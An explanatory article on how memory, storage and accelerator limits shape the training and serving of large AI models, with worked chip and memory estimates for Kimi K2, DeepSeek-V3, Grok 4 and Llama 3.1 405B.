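# Storage, memory and accelerator limits on training and running large AI models, and what they imply for general-purpose robots

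## The hardware a large model needs, and how it is measured

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of stored numbers. Companies train such models in data centers on thousands of specialised chips called accelerators, then run them for users on similar chips. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Each accelerator needs fast memory close by to supply it with numbers. The data centers also need ordinary servers, and drives to hold the training data and saved copies of the model. A shortage of any of these can delay a model or make it too expensive to run, so a forecast about AI usually depends on whether enough of each will be available in time, even if its author has not worked this out.

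Meeting a large model's hardware needs is harder for a general-purpose robot, which is one that can do most manual tasks in unfamiliar places without retraining for each. The model that controls it has to learn from physical data, such as camera recordings and joint movements, and often has to run on a small battery-powered computer inside the robot.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a word. During training, software feeds the model a huge number of tokens, measures the error in its prediction of each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model produces output for a user.

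Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. One such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP counts an amount of work, while FLOP/s (operations per second) is a speed. *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), which presents a software framework for estimating hardware needs, lists confusing the two among the unit errors that can silently invalidate a capacity plan. To process one token, the chip multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total. This takes about two operations per parameter, or about 16 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters.

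Each parameter also takes up memory. Eight bits make one byte, so a 16-bit number occupies two bytes, an 8-bit number one, and a 4-bit number half a byte. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise. A 4-bit format has only 16 distinct values, so software stores a shared scaling factor with each group of parameters to stretch those values over the range the group needs. Converting a model to fewer bits, called quantization, saves both memory and time. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives a rough rule that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, because common formats had already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

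Parameters tolerate the coarser formats well. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes GPTQ, a method that compresses a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per parameter in a few GPU-hours with minimal loss of accuracy. The intermediate results the model computes are harder to store in these formats. In larger models, some of them are about a hundred times bigger than the rest, and a simple 8-bit format cannot represent both sizes accurately.

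A chip's speed means little unless the number format is given. AMD's MI355X performs 5,033 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 10,066 trillion at 4, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*. In their headline figures, vendors often also assume that the chip can skip half the parameters because they are zero, which roughly doubles the number again. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, are widely quoted at 18 to 20 quadrillion FLOP/s at 4 bits, but Patel and Singh put them at about half that in ordinary ("dense") arithmetic.

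### Where the data sits

In everyday speech, "memory" covers both a laptop's RAM and the space on its drive. Strictly, it means RAM, which holds what the processor is working on. RAM is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. Storage keeps data without power but is far slower. Chip makers also count the flash chips inside a solid-state drive as memory chips, although the drive is storage.

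The fastest memory, SRAM, is on the same chip as the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the next fastest, consists of stacks of up to 16 DRAM chips beside the processor in the same package. Ordinary server DRAM is on modules near the server's general-purpose processor. Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in flash chips, and hard disks store it on magnetic platters.

Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, give rough figures for HBM, DRAM and flash, and Patel and Singh give the on-chip memory of an inference chip made by Groq. The hard disk's 0.3 GB/s is a typical rating for a large server drive. The fastest SSDs now read several times faster than the flash card in the table.

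| Where the data sits | Typical unit | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read it all once | Relative price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory (SRAM) | One Groq chip | 0.23 GB | 80,000 GB/s | 3 microseconds | No separate price: part of the processor |
| HBM | One HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 0.03 seconds | Formerly 4–5 times server DRAM; forecast 1–2 times by end of 2026 |
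| Server DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 1.3 seconds | 1 (baseline for memory) |
| Solid-state drive | One flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | 17 minutes | About 16 times a hard disk |
| Hard disk | One 30 TB drive | 30,000 GB | 0.3 GB/s | 28 hours | 1 (baseline for storage) |

The prices are the least reliable figures in the table. Makers sell HBM on confidential contracts, so Stanford's *Memory Prices* has only analysts' estimates for it. The HBM price multiples are for HBM3e, the generation before HBM4, and come from the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The price gap between HBM3e and ordinary DRAM was narrowing because a shortage had made ordinary DRAM more expensive. The price ratio between the two kinds of drive comes from an index by the storage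 vendor Vdura, reported by Forbes (2026).

Capacity is the number of bytes a memory can hold. Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a processor can read from it or write to it. An accelerator can read the full contents of an HBM stack about 34 times a second, but would need more than a day to read one hard disk. HBM is this fast because it has many data lines. A DDR5 module moves 6.4 billion bits per second over each of its 64 data lines, for a total of 51 GB/s. The HBM4 stack in the table runs each line at the same rate but has 2,048 of them, so its bandwidth is 32 times higher. That many lines are practical only over a very short distance, which is why HBM is in the same package as the processor.

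Either property can stop a model from running well. Reddi gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of HBM, so the model needs at least two, however fast each one is. Nvidia's later H200 has 141 GB and could barely hold the parameters, leaving almost no memory for the user's conversation.

Chip designers can also trade memory capacity for bandwidth, or the reverse. Groq's chips use only on-chip memory, and Patel and Singh report that serving a 70-billion-parameter model this way takes about 576 chips in nine racks, which together serve each user roughly ten times as fast as an H100. Qualcomm's AI200 card instead has 768 GB of low-power DRAM, with less bandwidth than HBM would give. Phones also use low-power DRAM. Ma and Patterson consider HBM infeasible in mobile devices, whereas a 16 GB low-power module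 delivers 51 GB/s on about 3 watts. Designers of battery-powered robots face much the same choice of memory.

### Arithmetic intensity and the break-even point

Whether a faster processor or a faster memory would speed up a given job depends on the job's arithmetic intensity: the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves from memory. Engineers call the resulting calculation the roofline model. Two times matter:

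- time for the arithmetic = operations ÷ peak FLOP/s
- time for moving the data = bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

A chip can do both at once, so the longer of the two sets the pace. They are equal when operations ÷ bytes equals peak FLOP/s ÷ bandwidth, and that ratio is the chip's break-even point. For the H100, with 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3.35 trillion bytes per second (3.35 TB/s), it is

989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 operations per byte.

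The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 occupies 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. When the model writes an answer for a single user, the chip must read all 16 GB to produce each new token, and it performs only two operations with each two-byte parameter, an intensity of 1 operation per byte. Reading takes 4.8 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would not make the answer noticeably faster.

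Now let the same model read a document of 2,000 tokens. All of the tokens are there from the start, and the chip can apply each parameter to every one of them after fetching it once. The intensity rises to about 2,000 operations per byte. Reading the parameters still takes 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes 32, so computing speed sets the pace and extra bandwidth would be wasted. Writing 2,000 tokens, with the same number of operations, would take about 9.6 seconds. That is 295 times as long, the break-even point again. (Both cases leave out the extra work of relating tokens to one another, and real chips fall short of both peaks.)

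At 16 bits, an H100 needs to work on roughly 295 tokens at a time to keep its arithmetic units busy. Operators get closer to this by processing many users' requests together, though the chip must still read each user's KV cache, the stored record of earlier tokens, separately. Using a shorter number format for both storage and arithmetic speeds up the chip whether memory bandwidth or arithmetic is the limit, but it does not lower the number of tokens needed. The MI355X, with 8 TB/s of bandwidth, breaks even at 629 operations per byte at 8 bits and 1,258 at 4 bits. But a byte holds twice as many parameters at 4 bits, so both formats need about 315 tokens.

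| Accelerator | HBM capacity | HBM bandwidth | Dense 16-bit speed | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 156 operations per byte |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 295 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 989 trillion FLOP/s | 206 |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 281 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7.37 TB/s | 2,307 trillion FLOP/s | 313 |

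The specifications come from Patel and Singh, who round the H100's speed to 990. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the B200 with slightly less memory, 180 GB.

### The memory wall

Computing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth for decades, and engineers call the widening gap the memory wall. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over twenty years peak computing speed grew 60,000-fold and DRAM bandwidth 100-fold. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, the memory maker Micron said that accelerators' computing speed roughly triples every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles, according to TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026). At those rates, the break-even point rises by at least half every two years, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of more and more jobs.

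Micron sells HBM and has an interest in presenting memory as the bottleneck, and the chips in the table only partly support its claim. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and bandwidth fourfold. This raised the break-even point by a factor of 1.8, while Micron's rates would give at least 2.25. All of that rise came with the H100. The H200 kept the same arithmetic speed and improved only the memory, so the break-even point fell. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has about 22 TB/s of HBM4 bandwidth per GPU according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* (2026). That is nearly three times the B200's bandwidth, though arithmetic speed has grown as well. The memory wall is therefore a fair description of the long trend, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens in any single generation of chips.

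Energy is one reason the gap is hard to close. Patel and Singh cite estimates that fetching 64 bits from DRAM outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an operation on the chip takes a few. The estimates are for an older manufacturing process, but Patel and Singh hold that the ratio has not improved in step with logic.

Measuring the world's AI hardware in FLOP/s alone will therefore overstate or understate how much inference it can do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold, as measured by an index that also counts memory and the links between chips.

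### The example model

Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish their sizes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the size of Kimi K2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, so it is a convenient example for calculations. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token, and Moonshot AI trained it on about 15.5 trillion tokens.

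The gap between 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones comes from a design called mixture of experts. Much of the model is divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The arithmetic depends only on the active parameters, so each token takes 64 billion FLOP, compared with 2 trillion if the model used all its parameters. The memory required depends on the total, because the next token may be routed to any expert and all of them must be available. The parameters fill 2 TB at 16 bits, 1 TB at 8 bits and 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Just holding them at 8 bits takes six B200s.

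The bandwidth needed again depends on the active parameters, at least with one user. At 8 bits per parameter, the hardware reads 32 GB for each token it writes. This takes 4 milliseconds at a single B200's 8 TB/s. It would take 0.6 seconds from one DDR5 module and 8 seconds from the flash card in the table, which works out to seven to eight tokens a minute for the card.

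## Counting the accelerators a training run needs

A language model performs about two operations per active parameter when it reads a token. Learning from that token takes about six, which gives the standard estimate of a training run's size:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Engineers call this the 6ND rule, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. The 6 comes from three multiplications of equal size, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes for a model built much like Kimi K2. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies each layer's inputs by the layer's parameters, and the last layer produces a prediction. The backward pass works from the prediction error back to the first layer, with two multiplications per layer. The first calculates how the error would change with the layer's inputs, and the backward pass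 uses that result in the layer before. The second calculates how the error would change with the layer's parameters, which the training software uses to adjust them. Each of the three multiplications takes two operations per parameter, for a total of six.

For the example model, the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of 250 billion operations per token for training DeepSeek-V3 on texts of 4,096 tokens, while the rule gives only 222 billion, based on the model's 37 billion active parameters. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, the rule is within 1% of the paper's count. Mixture of experts reduces the work done with parameters but not the work of attention,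 so attention makes up a larger share of the total. That share also grows with the length of the text, and at 128,000 tokens the rule is no longer a usable estimate. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), Moonshot AI's report on the model, doubling the number of attention heads (the units that compare tokens) from 64 to 128 would raise the operations for a text of that length by 83%.

### From operations to chips

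The number of chips follows from how much work one chip does in a day:

chip-days = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 86,400 seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves, and 40% is a common assumption for large runs. At 40%, an H100 with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. The example model needs about 87,000 chip-days, or 1,450 H100s running for 60 days.

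Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took far more compute to train, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. The same formula gives 14.6 million chip-days, or about 146,000 H100s running for 100 days.

In a separate analysis of the resources behind Grok 4, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, or only about 102,500 chips for 100 days. Both estimates can be right only if the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which would be very high for 16-bit arithmetic. xAI may have done some of the work at 8 bits, or one of the estimates may be off. Epoch AI derived the hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than 100,000 to 150,000 chips.

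### Checking the method against DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published its accelerator hours, so its run is a good test of the estimate. The company trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with the same 16-bit peak but slower links between chips, to comply with export rules. The 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which should take 2.31 million GPU-hours at 40% utilization. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours, 15% more, for pre-training, the main stage of training.

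Attention accounts for most of the gap. Including it raises the count to 250 billion operations per token, the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the prediction to 2.60 million hours. Using the measured utilization of 38.94% instead of 40% closes the small remaining gap.

Zhao and colleagues also give a utilization of 43.73% for the same run. The higher figure counts attention between every pair of tokens, while the lower one leaves out attention to later tokens, which the model cannot use. The utilizations of two runs are comparable only if both use the same convention.

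The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek may have calculated its total by multiplying a measured speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. It says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. A total calculated this way would leave out time lost to restarts, although DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier point in the run.

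*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately calculated a total of about 2.5 million GPU-hours, compared with DeepSeek's 2.8 million for all stages of training. Its cost estimate was $2.9 million, compared with DeepSeek's $5.6 million, mainly because it assumed a much lower price per GPU-hour.

Idle time accounts for some of the missing 60% of peak speed. A training step took 19.9 seconds, and GPUs spent about 2 of those seconds waiting for others to finish their share of the layers. Updating the parameters took another 0.3 seconds. For the rest of the step the GPUs were busy but still ran well below their peak, partly because up to 20 of each GPU's processor blocks were handling network traffic.

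### More chips or a longer run

A developer can get the example model's 87,000 chip-days from 2,900 chips running for 30 days or 725 chips running for 120. A shorter run gets the model to users sooner and reveals a bad training recipe earlier. But doubling the chips doesn't quite halve the time, because each chip then has less to do per step and spends a larger share of the step waiting. By Reddi's formula, a chain of 16 chips working on successive layers is idle 11% of the time if it processes 120 small batches of data per step. If twice as many chips share the same data, each chain gets 60 batches and is idle 20% of the time.

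A longer run avoids this loss and needs a smaller cluster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But chips and training methods keep improving, so a competitor who starts later with better ones may finish first. Epoch AI thinks the trend towards longer runs could end around 2027. If it does, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

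### Lower-precision arithmetic

DeepSeek carried out most of V3's multiplications at 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed compared with 16 bits. It kept attention and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about 1 trillion tokens, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's. Lower precision therefore seems to have little effect on quality.

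How much time the 8-bit format saved on V3 is unknown, because DeepSeek judged full-scale comparisons too expensive. Training ran at 385 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak and about 19% of the 8-bit peak. A 16-bit run at the usual 40% of peak would have been just as fast. The H800 adds up 8-bit products too coarsely, so DeepSeek's software had to move the partial sums to more precise units after every 128 numbers, which used up part of the theoretical gain. A shorter number format also doesn't reduce the time chips spend waiting for each other.

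Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips handle the scaling factors for short number formats in hardware, so they should come closer to the theoretical speed. But until someone measures a similar job on them, it is risky to assume that a shorter format will halve the number of chips needed. A planner who applied 40% utilization to the H800's 8-bit peak would have expected V3 to take about 1.3 million GPU-hours, even with attention included, and those hours would have run out halfway through training.

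### A sparser model

The example model has 384 experts and uses 8 of them for each token. Moonshot AI calls the ratio, 48, the model's sparsity. To choose it, the company trained a series of small models with the same number of active experts but different total numbers of experts. To reach the same error, models with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as models with a sparsity of 48, and models with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. If those ratios hold at full scale, a version of the example model with a sparsity of 8 would need about 2,450 H100s instead of 1,450 to finish training in 60 days.

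That condition is quite uncertain, because the small runs used between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and the final run used at least 3,000 times as much. The benefit also shrinks with each further increase in sparsity. Moonshot AI also tested a sparsity of 64 but chose 48 because sparser models are harder to run on many chips. Sparser models also need more memory.

### Where estimates go wrong

The answer depends heavily on a few inputs, as the example model shows.

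| Assumption | H100s needed for 60 days |
|---|---|
| 6ND rule, 989 trillion FLOP/s, 40% utilization | 1,450 |
| 13% more operations for attention, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 1,630 |
| 30% utilization instead of 40% | 1,930 |
| Peak speed that assumes half the parameters are zero | 725 |
| All 1 trillion parameters instead of the 32 billion active ones | 45,000 |

The last two rows are mistakes. Vendors also use the word "sparsity" for something unrelated to the number of experts. Their doubled peak figures apply only when two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, which is not the case in ordinary training.

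Utilization is harder to predict, because nobody knows it exactly before the run. The utilization that a published estimate implies is easy to calculate, though. In one of Reddi's worked examples, 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP spread over 8,192 GPUs takes 68 days. If the GPUs are H100s, they would be running at 8% of their peak. A comment in the same code gives about 100,000 H100-days at 50% utilization for the job, less than a fifth of the simulated total. Given the utilization DeepSeek achieved, the comment is the better guide. Failures also lengthen a run, and a utilization figure measured while everything is working does not include that lost time.

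The largest omission is usually the computing done outside the final run. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, the later stage that turns it into a useful assistant. Neither this total nor the widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers earlier research and test runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, most of it on such work and only about 10% on the final training runs of released models. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that a company wants to be sure of its method before it commits to a long and expensive run.

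If the final run typically took 10% of a programme's compute, the example model's 87,000 chip-days would imply 870,000 for the whole programme. But the estimate covers only OpenAI in one year, when it was exploring methods that others could later copy. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who knows what works can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. The compute used in the final run and in the whole programme can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its development as a whole probably used more.

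Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from how well each attempt scores, needs a separate estimate. For DeepSeek-V3 it was part of the 5,000 hours of post-training, too little to affect the chip count. Models trained to reason at length can need much more of it, and the 6ND rule with 40% utilization then underestimates the number of chips. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast the model can write out its attempts, so the same number of operations takes a chip longer than in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck.

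### Models whose size is secret

For closed models, outsiders have to guess the inputs as well. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, took 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and labels the estimate "Speculative". Epoch reasons from the likely size of earlier Claude models and considers anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP probable. That range corresponds to about 15,000 to 59,000 H100s running for 100 days. The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is wider, a factor of nine, because the main evidence is a remark that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

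There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, apart from informal guesses on forums. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its research updated in late November 2026, lists none. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so some of the 2026 models may well have taken several times as much as Grok 4, but that is an extrapolation from older models.

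## Fitting a training run into memory

The chips in a training run must store the model as well as do its arithmetic. Training takes several times as much memory as inference, because the software keeps extra numbers for every parameter and stores many intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its parameters take up 3 GB at 16 bits each, but training it takes at least 24 GB, not counting the intermediate results.

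### Sixteen bytes per parameter

Developers usually train in mixed precision: the chips multiply 16-bit numbers, while the software keeps 32-bit versions of whatever needs more accuracy. The rule that turns errors into adjustments is the optimizer, and the most common one is Adam. For each parameter, memory then holds:

- the parameter at 16 bits (2 bytes)
- its gradient, which measures how the prediction error changes with the parameter, at 16 bits (2 bytes)
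- a 32-bit copy of the parameter (4 bytes)
- a running average of recent gradients (4 bytes)
- a running average of their squares (4 bytes)

The 32-bit copy and the two averages take up 12 of the total 16 bytes, and engineers call them the optimizer state. Adam moves each parameter according to the average gradient, and uses the average square to take smaller steps where gradients are large or erratic. The 32-bit copy is necessary because each step changes a parameter very little. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit training format are 0.008 apart, so a change of 0.0001 would be lost to rounding, while the 32-bit copy lets such changes add up.

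A model with 1 trillion parameters therefore needs 16 TB, which is all the memory of 200 H100s with 80 GB each. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, a 2026 framework for comparing ways to split up training, uses the 16-byte count, but many real runs need more. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) lists 810 GB of parameters, 1,620 GB of gradients and 4,860 GB of optimizer state for Llama 3.1 405B. That is 18 bytes per parameter, because the gradients are stored at 32 bits. Moonshot AI also adds up gradients at 32 bits for Kimi K2, whose parameters and gradients alone take about 6 TB, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025).

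### Memory for activations

The intermediate results that the backward pass needs are the activations. Their size depends on how much text the chips process at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived a formula for one layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models:

bytes per layer = s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h)

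Here s is the number of tokens in each text, b is the number of texts processed together, h is the layer's width (how many numbers represent each token), and a is the number of attention heads. Storing one 16-bit number for every token and every position in the width takes 2 × s × b × h bytes. The 34 is a sum of such items:

- **Attention, 11.** The input takes 2, the three sets of numbers computed from it (queries, keys and values) take 6, and the input to the final multiplication takes 2. The last 1 is a mask recording which values the software randomly set to zero, a technique called dropout.
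- **The two-step block after attention, 19.** The input takes 2. The block then widens each token fourfold and applies a simple function, and storing the wide version before and after that function takes 8 each time. Another mask takes 1.
- **Normalization, 4.** Two steps that rescale the numbers each store their input.

The second term comes from comparing tokens. Each head calculates a score for every pair of tokens, or s² scores per text, so this term grows with the square of the text's length. For each pair, the software stores the score (2 bytes), a dropout mask (1 byte) and the score after dropout (2 bytes), for a total of 5 bytes.

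Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and 128 heads. For one text of 8,192 tokens, the bracket is 34 + 320 = 354 and the total is 5,987 GB. Nvidia's report gives the same amount as 5,575 GB because it counts 2³⁰ bytes to the gigabyte. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, is 16 times as long but needs 233 times as much memory.

| What the chips keep for one text | 8,192 tokens | 131,072 tokens |
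|---|---|---|
| All activations | 6.0 TB | 1,395 TB |
| All except the scores between tokens | 0.58 TB | 9.2 TB |
| Only the input to each layer | 0.03 TB | 0.54 TB |

Nobody stores 1,395 TB for one text, which would fill more than 17,000 H100s. FlashAttention processes the scores in small blocks and recalculates them in the backward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this makes attention's memory grow in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. Nvidia's figure for Llama is therefore about ten times what current software needs. The 34 is also only a rough guide, since many newer models have no dropout and use a different block after attention.

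Mixture-of-experts models tend to need more memory than the formula gives. The example model sends each token to eight experts, and the eight copies of every token's numbers take 16 × s × b × h bytes, compared with 2 × s × b × h in the formula for the input to the same block.

### Splitting the state across chips

The simplest way to use many chips is to give each one a full copy of the model and different training data. Every chip then also stores the same optimizer state. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced, removes this duplication in three stages. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, the memory per chip falls as follows:

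| What the chips share out | Memory per chip | Extra network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 GB | – |
| Optimizer state | 31 GB | None |
| Optimizer state and gradients | 17 GB | None |
| Optimizer state, gradients and parameters | 1.9 GB | 50% |

In the last version, also called fully sharded training, each chip has to fetch the parameters it lacks from the others just before using them. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes this as inefficient on slow networks or with small batches.

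Instead of sharing out the parameters this way, Moonshot AI divided the example model's layers into 16 successive groups and the experts in each group among 16 GPUs. One copy of the parameters and gradients is therefore spread over 256 GPUs, with about 24 GB on each. When there are more GPUs, each additional set of 256 holds another copy, and the optimizer state is divided among all the GPUs. Each H800 has 80 GB of memory and uses about 30 GB for everything except activations.

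Activations are harder to split. If successive chips hold successive layers, the first chip must start many batches before the first batch's results come back. Korthikanti and colleagues show that in a common schedule the first chip stores as much as all the layers would need for one batch, no matter how many chips are in the chain. Dividing each layer across several chips reduces that amount, but the chips must then exchange data within every layer. The paper's tests divided each layer across eight chips with fast links between them.

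### Recomputing activations

Software can also discard activations and recalculate them during the backward pass. If it keeps only each layer's input, stored activations shrink from 34 × s × b × h bytes per layer to 2 × s × b × h, plus the working memory for one layer at a time. This requires a second forward pass, which raises the computation per token from six operations per active parameter to eight, an increase of 33%. Korthikanti and colleagues measured a 30–40% increase in training time.

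Recomputing only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need few operations to calculate adds much less computation than recomputing all of them. In 2022, before FlashAttention was widespread, the best candidates were the attention scores between tokens. Recomputing these scores instead of storing them saved 70% of the activation memory for GPT-3 and added 2.7% to the operations. For a model with 530 billion parameters on 2,240 A100s, this and a better way of dividing layers raised utilization from 42.1% to 54.2%.

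FlashAttention has since made that choice unnecessary. *Code generation and runtime techniques for enabling data-efficient deep learning training* (2024) reports that recomputing attention when FlashAttention is already in use has a negligible effect on peak memory. Developers now recompute other parts of the model. For the example model, Moonshot AI recomputes normalization, the function inside each expert and some of the multiplications. The Korean company SK Telecom made a similar choice for its large model. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) says full recomputation slowed training by several tens of percent in preliminary tests.

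Choosing what to keep matters much more with long texts. Applied Compute, a company that trains models for businesses, worked with Moonshot AI's later and larger Kimi K3. With about 100,000 tokens on each GPU, a single function inside the experts needed over 100 GB for its stored results, more than an H100's memory can hold. The company kept only the function's input and recomputed the rest, which cut the memory needed to a sixth and took only a little more time.

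*Know What You Need* (2026) recomputes only a selected part of the discarded activations, so the gradients are approximate. Compared with full recomputation, each step took 18% less time when the software recomputed two-thirds of the selected layers' activations and 26% less when it recomputed one-third. The test used four H100s and a model with under a billion parameters. It is an open question whether approximate gradients would harm a trillion-parameter model over a full training run.

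### Shorter number formats and smaller optimizers

If training keeps a 32-bit copy of the parameters, storing the working copy at 8 bits instead of 16 saves only 1 of the 16 bytes per parameter, and storing it at 4 bits saves 1.5. Shorter formats save much more memory on activations. Moonshot AI stores the inputs to each expert's first multiplications and to its activation function at 8 bits, with a scaling factor for every 128 numbers. Small-scale tests showed no measurable harm. The company avoids 8-bit arithmetic because its preliminary studies suggested that it could reduce the model's quality.

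DeepSeek accepted that risk for V3, and so did SK Telecom, whose training speed rose by only about 10%. Nvidia's own benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 training on its Blackwell chips reached 1,048 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, about 47% of the B200's 16-bit peak, so the usual 40% of that peak is still a reasonable basis for planning.

Shrinking the optimizer state can save more memory. DeepSeek stored Adam's two averages at 16 bits, which saved 4 bytes per parameter. 8-bit Adam stores each average in one byte and saves 6 bytes. Muon, the optimizer used to train the example model, needs only one average, so it saves 4 bytes even at full precision.

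| Method | Bytes per parameter | For 1 trillion parameters | H100s filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit gradients | 18 | 18 TB | 225 |
| Adam, 16-bit gradients | 16 | 16 TB | 200 |
| Adam with 16-bit averages, 32-bit gradients | 14 | 14 TB | 175 |
| Muon, 32-bit gradients | 14 | 14 TB | 175 |
| Muon, 16-bit gradients | 12 | 12 TB | 150 |
| 8-bit Adam, 16-bit gradients | 10 | 10 TB | 125 |

Muon requires extra arithmetic because it adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole, which takes several rounds of matrix multiplication at every step. *Dion3* (2026) estimates that this would take 2% of the example model's training time, but calls the estimate very optimistic because it assumes that most of the work happens while the chips are busy with something else. In another set-up, it took 17%.

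### Moving state out of the accelerator

Server DRAM has more room for numbers that the chips need only once per step. Each of Moonshot AI's servers has 2 TB of it, compared with 640 GB of HBM on its eight GPUs. On a small cluster, the company moves part of the optimizer state to DRAM. It also moves all the activations that it neither recomputes nor compresses. The transfers run while the GPUs calculate, and Moonshot AI found that they did not slow training. It kept the same arrangement for the next version, whose technical report is quoted in Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5*.

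*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a much worse figure: moving the optimizer state to DRAM makes training two to three times slower, because the connection carries only 64 GB per second. Both figures can be right, since the slowdown depends on how much computing happens between transfers. Moonshot AI adjusts the parameters after every 67 million tokens, which take about 127 seconds to process on 256 GPUs at 40% utilization. If the optimizer keeps 8 bytes per parameter, each GPU's share is about 32 GB, which takes half a second to fetch and half a second to write back. With a batch a hundred times smaller, that second of transfer would nearly double the length of each step.

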